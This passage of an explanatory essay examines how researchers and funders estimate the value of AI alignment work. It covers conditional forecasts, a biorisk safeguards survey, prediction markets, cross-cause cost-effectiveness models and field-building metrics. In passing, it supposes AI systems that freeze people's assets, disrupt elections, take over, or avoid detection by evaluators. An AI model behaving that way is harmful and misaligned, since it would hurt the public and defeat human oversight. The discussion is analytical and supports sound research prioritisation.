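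The proposed wording doesn't distinguish a relative reduction from an absolute one. If the chance would have been 40% without the research, a 10% reduction could mean a fall to 36% or to 30%. The leaders would also be judging their own organisations' work. The longer survey didn't include the question, so the study has no detailed forecasts of the answer.

The 2026 forecasts described earlier don't fill this gap, because they depend on the speed of AI progress or the level of political will. To isolate the effect of alignment, a survey would have to ask the *AI 2040* authors to estimate the risk under each plan twice, once assuming researchers solve alignment and once assuming they don't.

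## Conditional forecasts as estimates of cause and effect

Even a survey that asked the *AI 2040* authors for both forecasts could give a misleading estimate of the value of research. People who suppose that researchers have solved alignment also revise their beliefs about anything the solution would be evidence of, such as how hard the problem was. Part of the fall in their forecasts comes from those revisions, and funding research would not cause that part.

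Let U be the catastrophe and X some event. P(U|X) is the risk for someone who learns that X happened. P(U|do(X)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, is the risk if someone intervenes to make X happen, leaving everything before it unchanged. Rain is more likely when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. The value of research depends on P(U|do(X)), but the two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters for P(U|X). Superforecasters could therefore report a lower risk without aligned AGI, apparently because they took its absence as a sign that nobody had built AGI.

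### When alignment was easy all along

In an invented example, alignment is either easy or hard, and nobody knows which. X is the event that researchers announce they have a solution.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that researchers announce a solution | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the announcement | 2% | 38% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 2% | 38% |

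The announcement does not change the total risk of 20%, so P(U|do(X)) is 20%. If alignment is easy, developers' ordinary methods would have worked anyway, and if it is hard, the announced solution fails on the systems that matter.

The conditional forecasts are nevertheless far apart. Researchers announce a solution in 45% of cases, and alignment was easy in 89% of those, so

P(U|X) = 0.89 × 2% + 0.11 × 38% ≈ 6%

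Without an announcement, the chance that alignment is easy falls to 18% and the risk rises to about 31%. A modeller who treated this gap of 25 percentage points in risk as the announcement's effect would estimate that a project raising the chance of an announcement by 0.1 points reduces risk by 2.5 basis points, when the true reduction is zero. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration gave a similar gap, about 22 points, for a theoretical solution to alignment. Since a gap of this size can arise without any effect, we can't tell from it whether the group expected a large effect or none.

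Most cases probably fall in between. Suppose the solution works and halves the risk when alignment is hard, from 38% to 19%. To find the effect, the modeller weights each case by its probability before the announcement:

P(U|do(X)) = P(easy) × P(U|X, easy) + P(hard) × P(U|X, hard)

This gives 10.5%, a true reduction of 9.5 points. The conditional forecasts are now about 4% and 31%, so the gap between them is nearly three times the effect. The correction works only if difficulty is the only hidden factor that matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the links between its events as an open question. It notes that AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy AI in a world where evaluators find power-seeking.

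Estimating a project's value from P(U|do(X)) takes a further step, because a project only makes a solution more likely. If the project raises the chance of a solution by 0.1 percentage points whether alignment is hard or easy, it removes about 1 basis point of risk. If all of that gain comes where alignment is hard, it removes 1.9 basis points, and if all of it comes where alignment is easy, it removes none.

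### Do warning shots make catastrophe more or less likely?

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. The conditional trees study included a question about one kind, in which AI systems shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. This would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

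The reader who was surprised by the experts' answer took the institute's diagram to mean that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after such an event. McCaslin and colleagues built the diagram by multiplying the whole group's average risk by the average relative risk for each question, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what any one expert believed. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the concerned group's hour-long forecasts were lower after two deadly incidents than without them.

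An incident is evidence of danger, but it also prompts people to act, and the reader thought it far from obvious which effect was larger. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at avoiding detection, which weakens the evidence an incident provides.

Besides the small sample and the weak reaction such an incident might prompt, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the incident could be particularly hard to recover from, or that the few people randomly assigned to the question happened to expect society to respond badly. The second explanation is another consequence of the small sample, but the first is more interesting because it concerns causes. A country whose AI systems have frozen people's assets for a year has already lost some control over those systems, so the incident could be a step towards catastrophe as well as a warning of one. Two deadly incidents,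 by contrast, needn't involve any lasting loss of control.

The pattern can arise without any of these explanations. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, or mild, with a 5% risk. A warning shot happens with probability 40% in the dangerous case and 5% in the mild one, and the reaction to it cuts the risk by a quarter in both. The forecast is then 27% if a warning shot happens and 19% if it doesn't, even though the warning shot lowers the risk either way.

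Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so some of that group clearly believed that such a reaction reduces risk. A survey could ask directly how likely it is that the response to an incident prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and how likely it is that the incident leads to a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened. The first answer minus the second is the reduction in risk, and neither question prompts respondents to revise their view of how dangerous AI was to begin with.

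### The biorisk study: fixing the danger, then adding safeguards

A survey can also describe the dangerous situation first and then change only the policy. The best example so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to TIME, it collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025. Such an epidemic would be far smaller than an existential catastrophe, but the questions have close to the structure that a valuation of alignment research needs.

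| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards had two parts. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the two parts lowered the forecast annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about nine-tenths of the increase that AI had caused. The 0.4% forecast assumes both parts, so a funder can't use it to compare the benefits of work on jailbreaks and work on screening. The institute's list of key findings leaves out the closed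 weights, although they may be the most expensive part for developers.

The last two rows are the most useful. In both, AI has given the same help to the same share of non-experts, so the largest hidden factor, how capable the models are, can't explain the difference between them. Other hidden factors could still bias the comparison. Governments that pass a screening law may be more competent in general, which would make the safeguards look too effective, or they may have passed it because of a recent attack, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are. Telling respondents that governments adopted the law for unrelated reasons would remove most of this bias.

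The step from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret. An AI that matches expert virologists on a test probably also helps people in ways the test doesn't measure, and it is a sign of fast AI progress in general. Preventing the high score, for instance by removing virology from the training data, might therefore lower the risk by much less than 1.2 percentage points.

### What happened to the forecasts

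Part of the scenario had already come true by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the experts' earlier answers reflected their beliefs, their forecasts should have risen to about 1.5%. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the same experts again.

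The nearest available check is a later survey of different people, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists surveyed gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, the same as the old baseline. The survey's definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough, and a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or more. Still, P(U|X) is supposed to describe the situation where people have learned that X happened, so this result is a bad sign for conditional forecasts, apart from whether they can estimate cause and effect.

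The same survey also asked respondents to predict the results of a real experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of the group with models, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median respondent had predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

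Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the group with models succeeded and 5% of the other group did.

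This combination seems better than either part alone. Because the trial assigned participants at random, it measures the effect of access to a model, at least for novices in a laboratory in mid-2025. The forecasts estimate how often novices with more skill would go on to cause an epidemic, which no trial can measure. However, the trial's result may not last. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The same page lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These put part of the screening safeguard into effect in one major economy, whereas the 0.4% forecast assumed that all major economies would act.

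A modeller can also write out the causal chain, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does. It estimates that AI assistance raises the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, and reviewers' median estimates were similar. Its baseline is half the survey's, but the increase is of the same order of magnitude, which is weak support for both estimates.

### Could the design work for alignment research?

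An alignment survey could use the same structure. It would first specify a scenario, for example one in which AI able to replace a company's researchers arrives in 2029 and the leading company spends 1% of its resources on safety. Respondents would then estimate the risk of a takeover with the current research effort and with a larger one.

Specifying the larger effort is harder than specifying a screening law. If respondents are asked to assume an output, such as a method that reliably detects hidden goals, they will infer that detection was easy. If they are asked to assume an input, such as a doubling of the number of technical researchers, they won't make that inference, but they will have to judge for themselves what the extra researchers would produce. The input seems the better choice because funders control it. The survey could specify that a donor decided on the doubling by tossing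 a coin, so that respondents don't treat the decision as evidence about anything else.

The question has to be about a change as large as a doubling because forecasters cannot report a difference of a few microdooms. Estimating the effect of one more researcher from the answer still requires a returns curve. The intervention must also be specific for the answer to be usable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a 2026 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk with and without "cost-effective mitigations". The experts rated every risk lower with mitigation, though all 24 stayed above 5%, but the improvement cannot be assigned to any particular programme.

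Respondents would also have to agree on more than the biologists did. Anyone ordering a dangerous DNA sequence has to go through a company, so a screening rule acts on a known step. People who disagree about how a misaligned system would take over also disagree about which step alignment research would affect, so the median of their forecasts may not match anyone's view.

Forecasts are hard to score in both subjects. A year without an epidemic favours a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by odds of only 1.012 to 1, so the final biorisk forecasts are almost as hard to check as forecasts of extinction. Nobody can score the forecast for the policy that governments didn't adopt. The biorisk researchers could score forecasts of the intermediate events, which were the date of the test result and the outcome of the trial, and forecasters did badly on both.

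Alignment research could have intermediate events of the same kind. Researchers might plant hidden misbehaviour in a set of models, randomly give half of the auditing teams a new detection method, and have forecasters predict how many more cases those teams will find than the others. The forecasters would also say in advance how each result would change their estimate of takeover risk. The trial would measure how well the method detects planted misbehaviour. Its effect on real misbehaviour would still be a guess, probably a weaker one than the guess that links laboratory skill to an epidemic.

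### Conditional prediction markets

Markets might seem to avoid the weaknesses of small surveys. In a conditional prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if U happens, and the market cancels all trades and refunds traders if X doesn't happen. A price of 6 cents means traders put P(U|X) at about 6%. In a second market, the trades stand only if X doesn't happen. The economist Robin Hanson proposed choosing government policies by comparing such prices, a system he called futarchy.

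The first example shows the known bias. Traders make money by predicting U in the cases where X happens, so their prices have to reflect everything X reveals. For example, a funder might pay for a research agenda only if a private review is favourable. If a favourable review means the risk is 10%, an unfavourable one means it is 30%, and the funding itself doesn't change the risk, the prices will be 10 cents with funding and 30 cents without. The agenda will then seem to remove 20 percentage points of risk. More traders won't help, because the prices already correctly predict the risk in each case, and the mistake is to treat the difference between them as the effect of funding.

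The same goes for the public versions of the conditional trees questions, which McCaslin and colleagues opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in August 2024 and also posted on the prediction market Manifold. The institute hoped they would provide more data on the warning-shot question. They can reduce the error from having four to six respondents, but they can't separate what a warning shot causes from what it reveals.

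Randomisation removes the bias here too. The funder could publicly promise to decide 5% of cases by coin toss and cancel the trades in the rest. Prices would then reflect the effect of funding, but traders would get their money back 95% of the time and would have little reason to study the question. Publishing the review before trading is easier and removes the part of the bias that comes from the funder's private information. Neither remedy works for a market on whether researchers solve alignment, because nobody can decide that outcome at random.

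Extinction markets also have incentive problems. Someone who thinks a contract on extinction by 2100 is overpriced at 5 cents has to tie up 95 cents until then to earn 5, which keeps prices too high. Someone who thinks it is underpriced can't collect if extinction happens, which keeps prices too low. Even a market on P(U) alone would therefore be hard to interpret.

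## Cross-cause models: comparing AI safety with other ways to do good

Comparing a one-basis-point reduction in catastrophe risk with a malaria net requires a common unit, and cross-cause models use years of healthy life. Converting catastrophe risk into that unit requires an estimate of how much life a catastrophe would destroy, which is usually not needed to choose between two alignment projects.

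The best-known public model is the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, a web tool that Rethink Priorities released in November 2023. It covers global health, farmed animals and existential risk, and reports results in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost. For animals, the tool scales the result down to reflect the chance that the species is sentient and how much welfare it can have.

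### How the 2023 model values an alignment project

The user enters a range of values for each input: the project's cost, the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the proportion by which it cuts the yearly risk, and the yearly risk of extinction in each of several future eras. The tool then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of 150,000 draws. In each draw, it

1. picks one value for every input at random from the user's ranges,
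2. decides at random whether the project has an effect, and whether that effect is good or bad,
3. decides whether the project prevents or causes a catastrophe in the next few decades,
4. counts the years of human life gained or lost up to a cutoff date, or records zero if the project changed nothing.

Dividing the average over all draws by the cost gives the DALYs per $1,000. The default cutoff is 1,000 years from now, with the population limited to what the Earth can support. The project affects the risk only for a few decades, so its value comes from helping humanity survive that period.

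### The defaults for AI projects

According to one user's notes, the tool's default "AI misalignment megaproject" costs $8–28 billion and has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, as in the earlier backfire examples, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. A small project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. The tool's documentation doesn't list these numbers and confirms only that AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk by default. However, another reader complained that $8 billion bought only a 3% chance of success, which roughly matches the megaproject's 2.7% chance of having any effect.

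With these odds, a project's expected benefit is only about 1.6% of its benefit if it works (0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3)). For illustration, suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 3% over the next few decades, and a $1 billion project would cut that risk by a relative 2%, or 6 basis points, if it worked. The expected reduction is 1.6% of that, or about 0.1 basis points. If extinction would destroy 1,000 years of life for 8 billion people, the project would avert about 80 DALYs per $1,000 in expectation.

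The team responded to the complaint by defending the low chance of success. It repeated the reasoning behind the logistic curve, arguing that extra effort changes little if alignment is very hard or very easy, and added that getting developers to adopt a solution would also be difficult.

The size of the effect is unclear. According to a reader who quoted the tool, the small project, if it works, reduces "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055". If these are absolute reductions, they equal 1 to 55 microdooms. But the documentation describes the input as a proportional cut in yearly risk, which would make the effect a tenth as large, 0.1 to 5.5 microdooms, for someone who puts baseline risk at 10%.

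The same user's notes give these results with the default inputs:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Campaigns for farmed chickens | 719 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 |
| Portfolio of biological risk projects | 132 |
| GiveWell's bar for funding a charity | 21 |
| Cash transfers | 1.7 |

The megaproject affects extinction risk in 2.7% of its draws, but it changes the outcome in fewer than 0.4%. Lowering the risk changes the outcome only in draws where extinction would otherwise have happened, and there are few of those.

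The ranking deserves little weight. The team had planned to choose defaults that reflected expert opinion but couldn't agree on them. It told users to put "very little trust" in the ones it published. One reader pointed out that, in the model, the megaproject was more likely than the small project to have no effect, though a larger sum should presumably be more likely to have some effect, good or bad. The team agreed. Another reader noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects. The team explained that, over 1,000 years, much of the value of such work comes from preventing disasters that kill many people without causing extinction.

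### Why the average changes sign

When the user sets the cutoff far in the future, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value, but the tool can't compute that value reliably. Rethink Priorities found that the average over 150,000 draws switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

A commenter suggested that this happens because a project with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction will matter in only one or two of 150,000 draws on average. At that rate, 22% of runs would contain no such case and another 33% would contain exactly one. If that one case is a backfire, the run's average is negative. A team member estimated that if projects backfire a quarter of the time, about a quarter of runs will come out negative.

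The few draws that matter also differ enormously in size. The model lets humanity spread into space at a constant speed v in every direction, so the settled volume, and with it the population, grows with (vt)³. The total life lived by time T is therefore proportional to

v³ × T⁴ / 4

Settling space ten times faster multiplies this by 1,000, and surviving ten times longer multiplies it by 10,000, while doubling the welfare in each life only doubles it. Rethink Priorities found that the speed of expansion and the time until extinction affect the result more than anything else. Nobody has evidence about either, so the result depends mostly on the upper ends of two guessed ranges. Even for simpler projects with short-term effects, values too rare and extreme to fit on the tool's charts could account for much of the average.

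Better computation solves part of the problem. The commenter proposed calculating the chance of preventing extinction separately from the value of preventing it, so that no random draws are wasted. Dickens had made an early attempt at the same comparison with his 2016 model, and he worked on this one as a contractor. He later wrote code for exact and numerical calculation in his spare time, but he had not rebuilt the tool on it because much of the tool depends on random draws.

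Exact calculation wouldn't remove any error caused by assuming that the inputs are independent. Suppose a project helps with probability 70% and does equal harm with probability 30%, and the future is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 100. If the chance of harm is unrelated to the value of the future, the project's expected value is proportional to 0.4 × 50.5, or about 20. If instead the project never backfires when the future is worth 1 unit and backfires 60% of the time when it is worth 100, the overall odds are still 70 to 30, but the expected value is about −10. Rethink Priorities warned that a link between backfire and the speed of space settlement could make the value "massively negative", though it knew of no particular reason to expect one.

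### Rankings under risk aversion

In another Rethink Priorities report from the same year, Laura Duffy asked whether existential risk work still looks good to someone who ignores the far future and is risk-averse. She counted only human life over the next 120 to 180 years, roughly the lifetimes of our grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren, and assumed the population would stay near today's level. She then described twelve hypothetical ways to spend $100 million on reducing existential risks from AI and other sources.

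A simple calculation roughly reproduces Duffy's results. Eight billion people living for 150 years is 1.2 trillion life-years, and 1.5 basis points of that is 180 million. If those 1.5 basis points cost $1 billion, that is 180 life-years per $1,000. Her model gives about 190 to 200 for projects of that size, roughly ten times the value of malaria nets.

Duffy recalculated the values for several attitudes to risk. A donor may dislike the possibility that their own money achieved nothing or did harm. They may accept that a donation can only change probabilities but dislike the possibility that it raised the risk. Or they may care most about avoiding the worst states of the world. In each case, the calculation gives extra weight to the outcomes the donor wants to avoid. She published the adjusted scores as powers of ten, which the table converts to ordinary numbers.

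| Spending | Risk-neutral | Dislikes making no difference or doing harm (low) | Dislikes possibly raising the risk (higher) | Wants to avoid the worst outcomes (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk project: 20% chance of an effect, 55% of effects good, 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 | −8 | −13 | 3 |
| Risk project: 90%, 55%, 1.5 basis points | 200 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Risk project: 90%, 90%, 1.6 basis points | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
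| Risk project: 90%, 90%, 7.2 basis points | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, Rethink Priorities' welfare estimates | 1,132 | 630 | 630 | 1,300 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare estimates | 73 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

The projects that remove 1.5 and 1.6 basis points of risk are almost equally good on average. But a donor who is slightly averse to doing harm should reject the one that backfires in 45% of the cases where it has an effect, and should still prefer the more reliable one to malaria nets. For such a donor, evidence that a safety project won't backfire is more useful than evidence that it would remove a little more risk.

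Hen welfare campaigns do well under every attitude to risk if Rethink Priorities' welfare estimates are right, because the campaigns probably work. If a hen's capacity for welfare is only 1–4% of a human's, the campaigns still beat every risk project with that 45% backfire rate when the donor dislikes making no difference or doing harm. Under the other attitudes, some of those projects match or beat the campaigns. The 7.2-point project beats the campaigns in all four columns. The comparison with animals therefore depends on a moral judgement at least as much as on any fact about AI.

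Some of the risk-averse results are fragile. Duffy's second formula for people who dislike making no difference scores the 7.2-point project at about −16 and the 1.6-point project at about 2. Both projects have the same odds of helping, so the larger one presumably scores lower because its failures are also larger. Duffy also writes that wanting to avoid the worst outcomes favours existential risk work over other causes, but in her summary table the 1.6-point project falls from ten times the value of malaria nets to roughly the same value.

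Her inputs were generous to risk projects, as she acknowledges. Even in her conservative cases, $100 million has a 20% chance of having some effect, whereas the AI megaproject in the tool has a 2.7% chance for at least 80 times the money. In her cases, a backfire also never does more harm than a success does good. The results also depend on what counts as moderate risk aversion, which Duffy set for the tool partly from a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would give up saving 10 people for certain only for a more than 5% chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person would switch at 1%.

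### The 2026 version

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities started a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a new model to divide them among existing funds. For each fund, the model estimates the effect in six future periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the fund under 14 worldviews that differ on animals, time and risk. To calculate each score, the model multiplies the fund's effect in each period by the worldview's weight for that period and adds the results.

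With this structure, the results depend heavily on the weight given to the last period. Suppose one fund produces 10 units of benefit now, and another produces 2 units now and a million after 500 years. If the last period has zero weight, the first fund is five times better, but if it has a weight of 0.1%, the second is about 100 times better. Laura Duffy confirmed to a reader that any weight meaningfully above zero has this effect. Averaging over worldviews reduces this effect, because five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the weight in the average, ignore everything more than 100 years away.

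The model also reduces the value of work outside AI by 40%, because advanced AI might make that work pointless or end civilisation first. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. When a commenter who thought 46% was too much for animal welfare, given the speed of AI progress, asked about the discount, Davis replied that raising it to 90% would hardly increase AI's share, because the model would still fund AI work only under worldviews with enough tolerance for long shots. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among catastrophic risks than in its other splits, because that division depends on very uncertain estimates of how dangerous each risk is. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, which reported the fund's first payments, still described both the model and the list of funds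 as works in progress.

### Two calculations of a researcher's value

In April 2026, two forum posts separately estimated what one safety researcher achieves. One is the career calculator that reports results in GiveWell-equivalent dollars, and the other is the estimate of life-years saved per year of work.

The career calculator starts with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of the field's total work cuts this by a relative 5%. A new graduate who works for 3.6 years, until advanced AI arrives around 2033, adds about 1.7 years of average-quality work to a total of 15,000. The calculator counts only 30% of that, because someone else might have taken the job. It assumes that about 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations, and that GiveWell's charities can save a life for $4,000. On these assumptions, it values the career at $13.6 million.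 A donor would have to give $5.1 million a year to match it, after the calculator discounts global health donations by about a quarter to allow for the arrival of advanced AI.

Multiplying the published inputs gives about 1,700 lives, half the reported 3,400, so the calculator must contain either an error or a step that the post doesn't describe. One of the stated sensitivities doesn't fit either. Lowering the chance of catastrophe to 0.38% halves the annual donation to $2.5 million, as it should, but lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% should give about $3 million, and the post reports $1 million.

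The largest problem is the 0.75% estimate, which the author attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, which would multiply the result by about 33. The author couldn't say where the lower number had come from and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The other estimate does not include a baseline risk. In its low version, the whole field has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point over 20 years. In its central version, the field has a 50% chance of lowering it by 5 points over five years. The gain is divided by the number of researchers, 10,000 in the low version and 2,500 in the central one, so the results are average effects per researcher, not marginal effects. The table converts all three results to the same units.

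| | Career calculator | Life-years, low | Life-years, central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per year of work | 0.005 microdooms | 0.0005 microdooms | 2 microdooms |
| What is at stake | 90 billion lives | 83 billion life-years, or about 2 billion lives | 500 billion life-years, or about 12.5 billion lives |
| Lives saved per year of work | about 460 | about 1 | about 25,000 |

The two versions of the life-years estimate differ by a factor of about 25,000. A factor of six comes from how much life is at stake, and the rest comes from how much risk a researcher removes. The career calculator and the central estimate differ by a factor of about 400 on risk, but the calculator also counts a longer future, which offsets a factor of seven. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from assumptions about the baseline, the returns to research and the size of the field.

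Neither calculation allows for harm. After commenters on the career calculator objected to this, the author suggested a correction in which each doubling has a 90% probability of cutting the risk by 10% and otherwise raises it by 10%. This would lower the expected benefit by only a fifth, which seems too little to satisfy critics who doubt that the average effect is positive.

Readers also questioned the comparison with global health. Someone who accepts the calculator's inputs could donate to AI safety instead, and one reader estimated that giving much less than $1 million a year would then do as much good as the researcher. The author had chosen GiveWell as the benchmark to persuade people who care about global poverty and doubt the danger from AI. For people already convinced of the danger, the relevant comparison is between doing safety research and funding it.

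### How much future is at stake

Duffy's short horizon and the calculator's 90 billion people are both attempts to avoid estimating the hardest input, how long humanity would last if it survived the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think existential risk is high tend to overestimate how long that would be. If the danger stays high in later centuries, surviving this century is worth less, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

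Let r be the risk of extinction in each century and v the value of a century of life. If the risk stays constant, surviving the present century is worth

v + (1 − r) × v + (1 − r)² × v + … = v / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth v / r, or five centuries of life. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the project is worth f × r × v / r, which equals f × v. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

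The career calculator uses the same formula with generations in place of centuries. Dividing 3.3 billion births per generation by a 2% risk from other causes gives 165 billion people. The calculator halves this because a catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the 8 billion people now alive, for a total of about 90 billion.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high because of AI and other new technologies, and that risk will fall close to zero if humanity gets through. An aligned superintelligence might keep the later risk low. The table shows how much this assumption changes the value of surviving this century.

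| Risk in later centuries | Value of surviving this century |
|---|---|
| 20% per century for ever | 5 centuries |
| 20% for 20 more centuries, then 0.1% | about 17 centuries |
| 20% for 2 more centuries, then 0.1% | about 640 centuries |
| 0.1% from the next century on | 1,000 centuries |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the safety that follows lasts. If so, a basis point of risk reduction is worth over 100 times as much as under constant risk. Someone who gives the two-century version a 10% chance and constant risk a 90% chance should value survival at about 69 centuries, 64 of which come from the unlikely case. Defenders of long-term work therefore aren't much troubled by doubts about the time of perils.

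One commenter on the 2023 tool valued getting through the dangerous period at 10⁷⁰ lives and thought the tool undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another replied that, with 10¹⁰ people per century, a future of that size requires a risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century, and that people who accept enormous values rarely consider correspondingly small probabilities. A larger population would allow a higher risk, but the objection is still a serious one. If each tenfold larger future is ten times less likely, every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the average, so the result depends on the largest future the modeller includes.

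In Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool, a longer time horizon also raises the value of existential risk projects but not of global health work, because the tool values health work using outside estimates such as GiveWell's and doesn't follow its effects over centuries. Saving lives or raising incomes might also change the long-run future, perhaps through economic growth, but nobody knows by how much or in which direction. Including those effects could narrow the gap between the causes by many orders of magnitude.

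A funder choosing only between alignment projects can mostly ignore the value of the future. If two projects reduce the chance of the same catastrophe in the same period, that value multiplies both benefits and cancels out of the comparison. It matters when one project lowers risk permanently and the other only for a decade, or when the funder is comparing alignment work with another cause, such as distributing malaria nets.

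## How funders and field-building programmes estimate their impact

A funder choosing only between alignment projects can also avoid estimating risk by measuring how much research each project produces. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and trains people for the field, took this approach in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). It evaluated a contest, a social event and a workshop from its own portfolio, all for people who already worked in machine learning.

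Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Other work counts for more or less according to six weights.

| Weight | Equals 1 for | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | a research scientist | professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
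| Ability | the average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an exceptional one |
| Relevance of the topic | adversarial robustness | hidden "trojan" behaviour in models 10, AI that avoids seeking power 100, topics with little bearing on safety 0 or 0.1 |
| Productivity | a researcher's peak years | lower early in a career |
| Time | work done today | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | someone certain to stay | the probability of still being in the field |

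A participant's total is the product of these weights, added up over the next 60 years:

QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt

The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it, summed over participants.

### From a prize budget to research years

The Trojan Detection Challenge offered prizes for finding hidden behaviour that someone had planted in a model. Its budget of $65,000 included $50,000 in prizes, and the centre's estimates imply about 200 entrants. The centre built up its estimate in four steps:

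1. As a placeholder, suppose each entrant has a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. That is 0.6 QARYs each, or 120 in total.
2. Many entrants are engineers, who count for only 0.1 each. The total falls to 45.
3. Replace the placeholder with the centre's estimate of how much the contest changes people's research. Before it, the scientists, professors and PhD students spend half their time on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, an average of 5.05. Afterwards 2% of their research moves to trojans, some of which was there already, and the average rises to 5.15. The total rises to 360.
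4. Allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount. The total falls to 26, or 390 QARYs per $1 million.

The fourth step divides the estimate for every programme for professionals by about 14. Most of this reduction comes from the discount, because at 20% a year, 60 years of research are worth only about 4.5 years of research today.

The table adds the results of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses the same method.

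| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize for AI that avoids seeking power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Safety workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
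| Funding an exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding an exceptional PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The centre values a year of the scientist's work at 84 QARYs because it rates their ability at 10 and the relevance of their topic at 10, which multiply to 100 before discounts. It also assumes they would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Even so, it estimates that one social event produces more QARYs, at about a hundredth of the cost.

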